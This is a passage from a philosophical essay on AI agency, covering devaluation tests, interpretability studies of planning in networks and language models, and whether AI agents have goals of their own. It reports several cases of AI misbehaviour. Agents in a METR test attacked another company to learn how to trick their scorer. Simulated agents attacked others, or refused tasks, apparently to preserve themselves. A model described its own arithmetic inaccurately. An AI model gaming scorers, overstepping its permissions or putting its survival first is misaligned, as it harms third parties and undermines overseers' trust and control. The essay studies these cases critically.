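- Class II systems can remember past inputs, but transform them by a fixed rule: $R_t = \mathcal{T}[I_t]$.
- Class III systems change the rule in response to their own outputs: $R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t]$, with $\mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$.

(These formulas leave out random noise.) Kagan and colleagues say that only Class III systems can be agents, but that being in Class III isn't enough. Their example of a Class III system is a simulated electronic component that slowly adjusts its sensitivity to recent activity.

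The coding agent could belong in Class II or Class III. Its context changes with everything it does, but its weights are fixed. Kagan and colleagues put a simpler electronic component in Class II because its internal state changes while the rule governing it stays the same. By that reasoning, the coding agent also belongs in Class II. Yet they list recurrent neural networks in Class III, and these can also run with fixed weights and a changing state. They also give thermostats as examples of both Class I and Class II. As with Floridi and Sanders's criterion of adaptability, the classification depends on what an observer counts as part of the rule.

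The hierarchy also doesn't separate acting for an outcome from acting from habit. The model-free learner with two levers changes its stored values after each press, so it seems to be in Class III, but it fails the devaluation test. A planner that takes the current worth of each food as an input could pass the test by following a fixed rule, which would put it in Class II. Anyone who thinks choosing actions for their expected outcomes is enough for agency therefore has reason to reject the proposed condition.

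### What a pass would show

If a language-model agent passed the silent version of the devaluation experiment, that would be good evidence, on the representational view, that the agent represents the outcome and its current value. To support Butlin's further claim that systems which search ahead act for reasons, the agent would also have to cope when the route to the outcome changed.

Defenders of active inference could describe devaluation as a change in which outcomes the agent expects for itself, but a planner that only maximised reward would also pass a devaluation test. A more distinctive test would be whether the agent seeks out information, since expected free energy gives weight to it. The models in the block-building experiment were weak at seeking information.

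An enactivist would probably take a pass as further evidence of adaptive capability, perhaps of a very impressive kind, but not of agency. The rats' food lost its value because it became associated with illness, and a rat has a body to protect. In the proposed machine version, an experimenter changes an outcome's value by setting a number to zero or writing a sentence. The agent may respond sensibly to the change, but the experimenter has decided what is worth having.

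The result matters little for Floridi's account, because interactivity, autonomy and adaptability don't require goals. It matters more for Davoody Beni's version of agency as a functional kind, which requires an agent to model what its actions would lead to. Dennett could count a pass as one more situation in which attributing goals helps predict behaviour, without needing to know how the agent passed.

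### Passing by imitation

A language model could pass at least the told version by drawing on human text. People have written a great deal about stopping work once the pay stops, and a model that writes plausible continuations of such text will stop too. Imitation could also make it fail. If it recognised the set-up from psychology papers, it might keep pressing as an overtrained rat does.

Schulz and Scheuber suggest a test of how much text alone could explain. Before an experiment, researchers give models from other developers the same input and ask them to predict the result. If the predictions are correct, the experiment can't distinguish the claimed process from a continuation of text. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a study in which GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after relaxation exercises. Three models from other developers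 correctly predicted the direction and size of both effects. When training has changed an agent's weights, Schulz and Scheuber recommend giving a copy without that training a written account of it instead. If the copy behaves the same way, reading the account was enough to produce the behaviour. They reviewed 43 published studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and found that no study of a machine trained on text had used a test to rule out text alone as the explanation.

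But a model can sometimes imitate people and act for an outcome at the same time. If the foods and levers are new, the model can't copy an answer from its training text. To continue the story as a sensible person would, it has to work out which lever brings the worthless food and avoid it. Schulz and Scheuber accept that a correct prediction doesn't show that a model lacks the process in question. On Butlin's account, a system that only learned to copy such choices still wouldn't be an agent, because of how it learned them. Someone who cares only about what happens when the model chooses could reply that the model has used information about an outcome to select an action, whoever's behaviour it learned from.

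The choice alone doesn't show whether the agent avoided the right lever because of its outcome, since matching words could lead to the same choice. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the agent's internal states while keeping its input the same, because the text it reads then can't explain any difference in its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore examines what agents represent as well as what they do.

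## Evidence from inside: do representations guide action?

The coding agent could have an internal state that predicts what the tests will return, but not use it to choose its edits. Finding the state would show only that the information is there. To show that the agent uses it, researchers would also have to change the state and see whether the agent edits differently.

### Reading a state and changing it

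Researchers look for such states by probing. A linear probe uses learned weights $W$ and $b$ to turn the network's state $h$, a list of numbers, into a score for each possible answer, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Researchers fit the weights on cases where they know the answer, then test the probe on new cases. Suppose the state is (1, 0.5), the fitted weights are (1, −1) for "right" and (−1, 1) for "left", and $b$ is zero. The scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so the probe outputs "right".

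Researchers can also use the same weights to intervene on the state. Adding the "left" weights gives (0, 1.5), which the probe classifies as "left". If the system now turns left, the state was helping to steer it. If its behavior doesn't change, the probe may have found information that the system doesn't use.

Probing and intervention both need controls. A powerful probe can learn to compute the answer itself, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on the raw input or on the internal states of an untrained network. Any change to a state can disturb behaviour, so they compare a targeted change with a random one of similar size.

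The Othello network that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss was an early demonstration of the two methods together. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves, given only as lists of squares. On new games, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. A non-linear probe misread as few as 1.7 per cent of the squares, compared with about 26 per cent in an untrained network. Linear probes did badly, but in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found a linear version of the board in the same network, so a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing.

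Li and colleagues then altered the model's activity until the probe's output showed one square changed. Against the legal moves on the altered board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position before the intervention and 0.12 after it. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game could reach, so the model can't have been reproducing games from its training data. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models of various designs also learn the board layout when trained on the game.

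The board representation guides the network's output, but this is not yet evidence of action, because the network was trained to continue random games rather than to win them.

### Plans inside a game player

Sokoban is a better test because it requires planning. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game. The network still behaved as if it were planning. For instance, it solved more puzzles when researchers made it wait before its first move.

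Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would step onto it, whether a box would leave it, and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board alone. Combined over the whole board, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the network had to stand still for five steps, the plan the probes decoded became a better predictor of its later actions.

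To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" weights at squares on the short route and its weights for a direction at the square where the long route began. The player then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with about 30 per cent with random weights. A similar change to a box's route worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent with random weights.

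In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan in a network of the same design without a probe. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means that the player will push a box right from that square. Other channels represent pushes in other directions or the player's own path. Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

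Changing these channels also controlled the player's moves more reliably than using probes to change the network's state, with success rates of 53 and 21 per cent respectively for the player's own path. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had partly relied on channels that vary with the plan but don't produce it. A probe can therefore detect a real plan but mislead researchers about where in the network it is.

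The connections between channels show how the network plans. Some of them extend a path by one square in the direction of a move, so together they encode where each move leads. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase it. If two routes look equally good, both are active until the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. This mechanism is part of a model of what actions lead to, although the network's training was "model-free", a term that describes how engineers trained it and leaves open how it chooses.

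### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a case where a language model plans a sentence ahead, even though it produces one token at a time. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". At the line break, before it wrote the second line, its activity already included patterns for "rabbit" and "habit".

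When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line with a different ending and different words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they inserted a pattern for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The next line ended with the corresponding word in 70 per cent of cases, usually after a phrase that made sense of it. In the "grab it" poem, the intervention had an effect only at the line break.

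Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use "latent planning" only for cases where an internal state causes a particular later word and also shapes the words before it. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. In the Qwen-3 models they studied, this ability increased with size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing couplets.

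Other models have information about the coming rhyme but don't use it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied 14 open models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at the best layer changed the rhyme to match the other poem's 63 per cent of the time. In the other models, it had almost no effect, and they kept relying on the activity at the rhyme word in the previous line. *What's the plan?* (Maar and colleagues, 2026) had already reported the same for most open models of up to 30 billion parameters.

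Ma and Rui question interventions too, because a state that researchers insert might have effects that the same state doesn't have when it arises naturally. This objection applies less to suppressing a state that is already there, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit".

A model's explanation of what it is doing can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Internally, one pathway had estimated the approximate sum while another worked out the last digit. The coding agent's explanation of an edit could be just as unreliable.

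### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Raghu Arghal and colleagues, studies a general-purpose language model that reasons in text before each action, which makes it closer to the coding agent. The model is GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI has published. At each step, it received a grid of symbols, with A for its position, G for the goal and # for a wall, and had to choose one move. It was instructed to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids were 7 to 15 cells on a side and ranged from open floors to mazes, and the model made ten attempts at each of 300 grids.

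The model's moves were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. They were optimal 100 per cent of the time on open floors and 66.6 per cent in mazes. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference. A model that had only learned to move down and to the right would have done worse on some of these versions.

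Arghal and colleagues looked for a map by training probes to predict what each cell contained from the model's activity just before it began to reason. A non-linear probe was right about roughly 70 per cent of cells. Its accuracy was highest on grids 11 cells wide, at 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe on the same grids. The decoded map marked several neighbouring cells as the goal and showed walls poorly. But even on the largest grids, the probe's best estimates of the goal and agent positions were on average less than two steps from the true ones.

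Another decoder predicted the next ten moves all at once. From the model's activity before reasoning, it got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five moves all right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 and 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, because routes often continue straight for several cells, and a decoder can learn that from its training examples without learning anything about the model's plan. Larger decoders didn't consistently do better, which suggests that the decoder wasn't solving the mazes itself, but it could still have learned which routes are common.

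After the model reasoned, the probes' accuracy in decoding its next move rose to 66.5 per cent, while their accuracy in decoding its map fell from 75 to 60 per cent and longer plans became harder to decode. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning reorganises the information, shifting it from the general layout towards the immediate choice. A simpler explanation may be that the model has usually written down its chosen move by the end of its reasoning, so it can take the move from its own text and has less need of a map.

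Arghal and colleagues also used the decoded maps to explain the model's mistakes, much as Alice's wait at the bus stop makes sense if she believes the bus still runs. Averaged across grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Some of this could be luck, because one or two of the four moves are usually right on any map, so between a quarter and a half of the mistakes might be right even on an unrelated map. The result was well above that range on fairly open grids, where it reached 88.4 per cent, but within it in full mazes, at 37.4 per cent. The model's moves also fitted the real grid (about 87 per cent) better than the decoded map (82.5 per cent), so the decoded map is probably an imperfect copy of whatever the model uses.

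Arghal and colleagues mainly studied what can be decoded from the model's activity, but they also ran some preliminary interventions. They replaced some of the activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. The move did change when they replaced the activity at all layers together, either at the symbols that spell out the grid or just before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed at the grid's symbols is almost the same as showing it another grid, so this isn't good evidence that the model uses an internal map. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the representations they decoded affect the model's moves.

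### The useless key

In one set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the unneeded key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

These detours were rare. On average, about 97 per cent of moves were optimal, and only about two in a hundred were mistakes in the direction of the key. Picking up the key may have required no extra moves when it lay on a shortest route, so the mistakes are better evidence of attraction than the pickups. In a third set of grids, two routes were equally short and one of them contained a useless key. The model picked it up in 67.3 per cent of runs, while an agent with no preference would be expected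 to do so in about half.

Nearly all of this behaviour fits the stated goal. The model went for the key when it needed it and usually ignored it otherwise. The goal doesn't explain why the model was sometimes drawn to a key it didn't need. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. This attraction could be a weak second goal, or something more like a habit, where the key triggers an approach whether or not it is useful.

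The instructions may also have caused a few of the detours. They explained how keys and doors work, and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. If the model received this text even when there was no door, it might have misapplied the instructions, pursuing the stated goal with a mistaken idea of what that goal required.

Researchers could separate these explanations by removing the paragraph about keys or replacing the key with a meaningless symbol. They could also tell the model that the key is worthless, as in a devaluation experiment. Probing might help too, but Arghal and colleagues probed the model on grids without keys, and their map had no category for a key or a door, so their results can't show whether the model expected a door when it went for the key.

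### What the views make of it

The Sokoban networks fit the representational view well because they have states that indicate a route, training gave those states their role, and changing them changes the route. Davidson's climber example shows that a state must also cause behaviour in the right way. Taufeeque and colleagues trace how the states that indicate a route cause moves. These path channels feed into other channels that pick out the next move at the player's position, and those channels determine the output. Since the network evaluates routes before it moves, Butlin could say that it acts for reasons. It also seems to meet Davoody Beni's condition, because it compares what different actions would lead to.

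Each step slightly reduced the network's reward during training, and the network generally takes short routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't represent length. A short route usually wins because it connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. Dennett would be interested in the missing representation. A realist can identify a state that represents the planned route, but not one that represents a preference for short routes. For an instrumentalist, the preference is as real as the plan as long as it predicts what the network does. Floridi's criteria don't depend on any of these findings.

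On the predictive-processing view, the chess program's main defect was that its model left out the program itself. The Sokoban network does represent where the player will step. However, when Bush and colleagues tested it on levels with no player, it still worked out routes for the boxes, so it may treat the player as another piece on the board. A defender of active inference would also look for exploration. In a version of their task that they left out of the main study, Arghal and colleagues hid most of the grid until the model came close enough to see it. The model ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen, and the more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking also went back and forth needlessly.

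Enactivists can object that the experimenters supply the representations' content. Bush and colleagues chose which concepts to look for before training a probe, and labelled the training examples themselves. Lindsey and colleagues named the patterns in Claude and grouped them by hand. On this view, the network contains numbers that vary and have effects, and "this box will go right" is a description that people have added, just as an engineer could write "too cold" on one of the thermostat's contacts.

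Researchers choose how to describe a pattern of activity, but their description doesn't determine what happens when they intervene on the pattern. Calling a pattern "right", as Bush and colleagues did, didn't guarantee that adding it would send the box to the right. Predictions based on these descriptions can fail, as they did in most of Ma and Rui's models when they changed the activity at the line break.

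An enactivist can accept this and still deny that the pattern is true or false of anything, since Hutto and Myin don't think a pattern has content just because it varies with the world and controls behaviour. Evidence from the Sokoban network partly answers this objection, because the network erases a planned path that runs into a wall, whether or not a researcher calls it a mistake. But people chose the reward that makes one path better than another, so an enactivist in the tradition of Barandiaran and Almendros would still call the network's play an operation, however much planning it involves.

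## Do AI systems have goals of their own?

People chose the reward for the Sokoban network, and a user asks the coding agent to correct the tax. If a system only pursues goals that others give it, it is hard to see how it could act on its own behalf. Philosophers distinguish intrinsic ends, which a thing has because of what it is, from extrinsic ends, which someone else gives it. Survival is an intrinsic end of an organism, and cutting is an extrinsic end of a knife.

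Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, traces the distinction to Aristotle. An oak grows, feeds itself and produces more oaks because it is an oak. A bed is for sleeping on because people make it and use it for that. It burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and if it falls apart, someone has to put it back together. Fourie thinks AI systems are like the bed, but more complicated, because people impose ends on them at several levels and these ends can conflict. For example, the web shop's owner wants the tax to be right, while the company that runs the coding agent may want it to finish cheaply.

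Heylighen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from biology in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He points out that a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself, whereas a thirsty animal looks for water. Animals do this because natural selection eliminated the ones that didn't. It also gave the survivors internal substitutes for selection, which Heylighen, following Donald Campbell, calls vicarious selectors. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. In his view, language models have no such drive and instead produce outputs for people, taking their goals from those people's prompts.

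### Four answers

But if natural selection set the goals of organisms, those goals came from outside too. If a goal is a system's own only when it originates in that system, organisms may not have goals of their own.

We make too much depend on history if we reply that only a designer's product serves someone else, since a designer has purposes and evolution does not. Suppose biologists built a bacterium molecule by molecule, identical to a natural one, to remove sugar from waste water. It would need sugar exactly as the natural one does, so it would be odd to say that only the natural one seeks sugar for itself.

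Enactivists would look instead at whether the system's existence depends on success. This test treats the two bacteria alike, but it should exclude dependence that someone else imposes through a threat. If gangsters threaten to kill an accountant unless he falsifies their books, his life depends on doing so, but falsifying them is still the gangsters' goal, while he is trying to stay alive. Similarly, threatening to delete the coding agent whenever the tests fail would not make passing them its own goal. At most, the threat would give the agent a reason to pass them if it already wanted to survive. The bacterium, by contrast, starves if it finds no food, without anyone imposing that consequence.

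Even with this qualification, dependence can't fully explain what makes a person's goals her own. A woman may want her grandchildren to do well after her death, but her existence can't depend on whether they do. Her goal seems to be her own because she could think it over and give it up. Being able to revise a goal also explains how someone can make an inherited goal her own. A farmer's daughter who considers leaving the farm and decides to stay has made farming her own goal, even though her parents chose it first.

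However, a dog can't reconsider its goals in this way, and it seems wrong to conclude that a dog looking for food is pursuing someone else's goal. Revising a goal also requires a standard to judge it by. The farmer's daughter judges farming by other things she cares about, which she acquired from her upbringing. The coding agent can drop a plan or tell the user that the task is a bad idea, but it would be relying on standards it acquired in training. The difference is that she can question each of her standards over the years, whereas the agent's weights stay fixed while it works.

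The easiest answer to test is that a system's own goals persist when its instructions change. If the user tells the coding agent to forget the tax and write a help page, and it does so and never returns to the tax, then correcting the tax was only the user's goal. But a goal that persists isn't necessarily the system's own. A thermostat with a jammed dial keeps heating the room to 19°C whatever the householder wants. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests from any user, and a model that keeps refusing may only be serving the developers' goal.

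I don't expect any one of these answers to replace the others, because they explain different things. Dependence explains how success can be good *for* the system, which matters most when we ask whether it acts on its own behalf. Revision explains why we hold people, but not dogs, accountable for what they want. Persistence is mainly evidence that a goal doesn't come from the latest instruction.

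### Goals that nobody requested

A system may also pursue something that its instructions don't mention. Fourie explains this with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is that imposing an end also makes the conditions for reaching it necessary. An agent with a year-long task must still be running when the year is over, so it might protect itself even though survival matters to it only as a means to completing the task.

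In August 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that had attacked another company during a test without being asked to. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the most common reason in the agents' reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The best explanation is therefore that the agents attacked to get a good score. That goal came with the test, and the attack would presumably have served no purpose if the score had stopped mattering. In an earlier progress report, METR (2026) said it knew of no agents that, outside artificial scenarios, had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

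### Building reward out of need

Some researchers have tried to supply what is missing by making a system's rewards depend on its needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal by a set of internal variables, such as blood sugar and body temperature. Each has a setpoint, the value that is best for the animal. The further the variables are from their setpoints, the stronger the animal's drive:

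$$D(H_t)=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|h_i^{*}-h_{i,t}\right|^{n}\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $H_t$ is the animal's internal state at time $t$, $h_{i,t}$ is the level of variable $i$, and $h_i^{*}$ is its setpoint. The numbers $n$ and $m$ control how the deviations combine. If an outcome such as a meal changes the state by $K_t$, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r(H_t,K_t)=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)$$

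Suppose $n$ and $m$ are both 2, so the drive is a straight-line distance. An animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water has a drive of 5. A meal worth 3 units reduces the drive to 4, for a reward of 1. A drink worth 4 units reduces it to 3, for a reward of 2. If the animal weren't thirsty, the same meal would reduce its drive from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. If it were neither hungry nor thirsty, the meal would take it 3 units past its setpoint, for a reward of −3.

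Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, emphasise that the same food can be rewarding to a hungry animal and punishing to an overfed one. Here the animal makes the food worthless by eating, whereas in the devaluation experiments the experimenters had to do so.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward is equivalent to keeping the variables close to their setpoints over time, as long as the animal values early rewards more than late ones. For example, suppose the drive starts at 5. One course of action reduces it to 0 immediately and keeps it there. Another lets it rise to 9, leaves it there for a step, and then reduces it to 0. The rewards add up to 5 in both cases, because the final fall makes up for the earlier rise. An animal that valued early and late rewards equally would therefore have no reason to avoid a long and dangerous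 deviation that it could correct later. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the first course is still worth 5, but the second is worth only −4 + 0.81 × 9, or 3.29.

The theory also accounts for behaviour that looks like foresight. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature dropped less and less over eight days. When the signal came without the alcohol, their temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to compensate in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same, because a fall in temperature increased its drive.

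Yoshida and colleagues report that researchers have since combined this kind of reward with deep neural networks and used it successfully in real-world systems as well as simulations. They present it as a way to meet several needs without a reward system outside the agent's body. The agent does calculate its reward internally, but a programmer still chooses the setpoints. Keramati and Gutkin note that the drive can be treated as surprise, and their setpoints raise the same question as the expected states in active inference. In a simulation, a large deviation from a setpoint need not have any effect beyond producing a large number. A robot does stop when its battery is empty, but someone can recharge it.

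### Language models that can run out of energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight language models as agents on a simulated grid, without ever telling them to survive. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and reaching an energy source gave 50. An agent that ran out of energy died and disappeared from the grid. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or attack others and take their energy.

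In the harshest test, two agents with 20 units of energy each stood next to each other in a world with no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini models did so in 50 per cent, while the remaining models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. These percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model.

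In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. When the route was safe, GPT-4o always complied. When it led through poison, GPT-4o and three smaller models complied in only 33.3 per cent of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Masumori and Ikegami take the refusals as evidence that self-preservation overrode the task. But the models that always complied got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, perhaps because the poison killed them. If so, an agent that turned back may have concluded that the task was impossible.

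The prompt's wording is a bigger problem. Masumori and Ikegami didn't instruct the agents to survive, but they told them in the prompt that agents without energy "die" and that they could "attack and kill" others. One agent's output included, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." This sounds like something a film character would say, and Masumori and Ikegami themselves suggest that the models learned to reason about survival from human text.

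Masumori and Ikegami also ran a control in which they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. They think GPT-4o's result may indicate a genuine survival instinct, because the model attacked less when it was told it was playing a game. I think the result is evidence against one, because the agents needed as much energy as before, so the change in behaviour must have come from the description. A defender could reply that the sentence changed what GPT-4o took to be at stake, as it might for a person, but then the attacks depended on what the model had read about its situation and not on the need for energy itself.

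A need doesn't guarantee survival behaviour either. Fortune (2026) reports that one simulated society of AI agents, run with GPT-5-mini, lasted only seven days because the agents forgot to prioritise their own survival.

### OpenLife

The energy in these simulations was only a number in a program, but the agents in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) had to pay their own running costs with real money. The six agents, built on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, had internet access, online accounts and a means of payment. Nobody gave them a task. Each use of a language model reduced an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out counted as dead. Masumori and colleagues therefore describe the budget as a metabolism.

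OpenLife adds a lasting memory to the language model and wakes each agent at regular intervals. It also gives each agent files describing how to act and who it is, which the agent can rewrite. Early on, the first agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After Masumori and colleagues lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its self-description as a message to the next self to wake up.

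Masumori and colleagues followed the agents for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. They classified about 10,500 chat messages as reactions if someone else had written in the previous 15 minutes, and otherwise as spontaneous. They also measured how distinguishable the agents were by the content of their writing. At first, the agents mostly reacted to others and were hard to distinguish. Later, most messages were spontaneous, and the agents' self-directed writing became more distinctive, although their conversation did not.

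The budget was supposed to make the agents earn enough to keep running, but none did before their initial 600 dollars ran out. From 9 May, Masumori and colleagues kept them running with an allowance of 15 dollars a day. The only success came on day 85, when a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of sami's essays. Sami discovered the sale about a day later.

Masumori and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the internet, where an agent can't easily open an account or earn money. But they also found that a language model good at solving problems people give it is much worse at finding the problems it must solve to keep itself running. This is some evidence against the idea that the models already had a strong goal of surviving and only lacked the opportunity to pursue it.

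The increase in spontaneous activity has a more ordinary explanation. The software's default instructions described each agent as a personal assistant with "no independent goals" that should not pursue self-preservation. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed this description and called the agents artificial life instead, and spontaneous activity then rose steeply. They acknowledge that they can't separate what emerged on its own from what they caused by changing the description, and that the agents sometimes came across the project's ideas about artificial life.

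By the standard of persistence, OpenLife gives little support to the claim that the agents had their own goals, since their behaviour seems to have changed with their instructions. It gives more support by the standard of revision, because the agents rewrote the files that guided their later actions, though not the weights of their underlying models. It is less clear whether it meets the standard of dependence.

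### Is a simulated need a need?

Simulated hunger may be a need, even though a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. When an agent on Masumori and Ikegami's grid ran out of energy, the program really stopped running it. If a need is just a condition that a system must meet to keep going, the agent needed energy.

But the agent's energy fell only because someone had written a line in the program that subtracted a unit or two at each step. Deleting that line would remove the agent's need for energy without requiring any other change to the agent. No comparable change could free a bacterium from needing food, because its need comes from its precariousness.

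OpenLife is somewhere in between. Running a language model costs money, and nobody can remove that cost by deleting a line of code. But other people can pay it, as Masumori and colleagues did when the money ran out, and if nobody paid, someone could still restart the agent from the files it left behind. The agent also needs money only to keep running, since spending it doesn't produce the model or repair its weights.

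I think this dependence is real but shallow. A person on a hospital ventilator also depends on others to keep a machine running, so a need can be real even when others help meet it. But the patient's body still has to work to stay alive, while the stored agent has no such work to do.

### Separating the need from the text

Even if an AI system has a real need, that need might not cause the behaviour that seems to serve it. Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values from their training text. People often write about avoiding death, so a model might act to preserve itself because of that text rather than because of a need. To find the cause, researchers would have to vary the need and its description separately.

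Researchers could start by keeping the need but removing the familiar words for it. Agents would use up a quantity with an invented name, be told nothing about death, and see other agents disappear when theirs ran out. If the agents began to conserve the quantity, this would show that they didn't need the familiar words to do so. A model might still recognise a survival game, so it would help to use rules that don't resemble ordinary hunger. For example, the quantity might have to stay between 40 and 60, with a sudden signal that it is about to rise.

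Researchers could also tell the agents that they will die when their energy reaches zero, but let them continue unharmed when it does. An agent that responds to what actually keeps it running should stop seeking energy once it finds that running out does no harm, while an agent that is continuing a story about starvation may keep asking for food.

In a longer experiment like OpenLife, researchers could run agents in pairs with the same model, instructions and starting memory. One agent's budget would depend on what it earned. Its partner would receive the same payments at the same times whatever it did. If both became equally thrifty and tried equally hard to sell books, the need to earn would not explain it. The allowance in OpenLife was an accidental and much cruder version of this comparison. After the allowance began, the agents wrote less overall, but the share of spontaneous messages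 stayed high even though they no longer had to earn money. This suggests that the threat of running out of money wasn't what made them spontaneous, but it isn't conclusive because Masumori and colleagues kept changing the system in other ways.

Homeostatic learners are also a useful comparison because they can start without any human text. Keramati and Gutkin's agent can't have learned to prepare for the cold by imitating a story about someone keeping warm. If researchers trained a language model with a homeostatic reward, they could use Schulz and Scheuber's method and compare it with a copy that has read about the training but not undergone it.

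Survival behaviour that an AI agent learned from text may still be relevant to the agent. An animal that spits out a bitter berry isn't thinking about death either, and it inherited the response from ancestors that faced the danger. But the aversion to bitterness evolved to protect bodies like the animal's own, whereas the survival habits in human text suit human bodies. A model that has only borrowed these habits would be expected to be cautious when a situation resembles human danger and careless about what keeps the model running. It might refuse to step on a square marked "poison" but spend its last dollar on checking the time.
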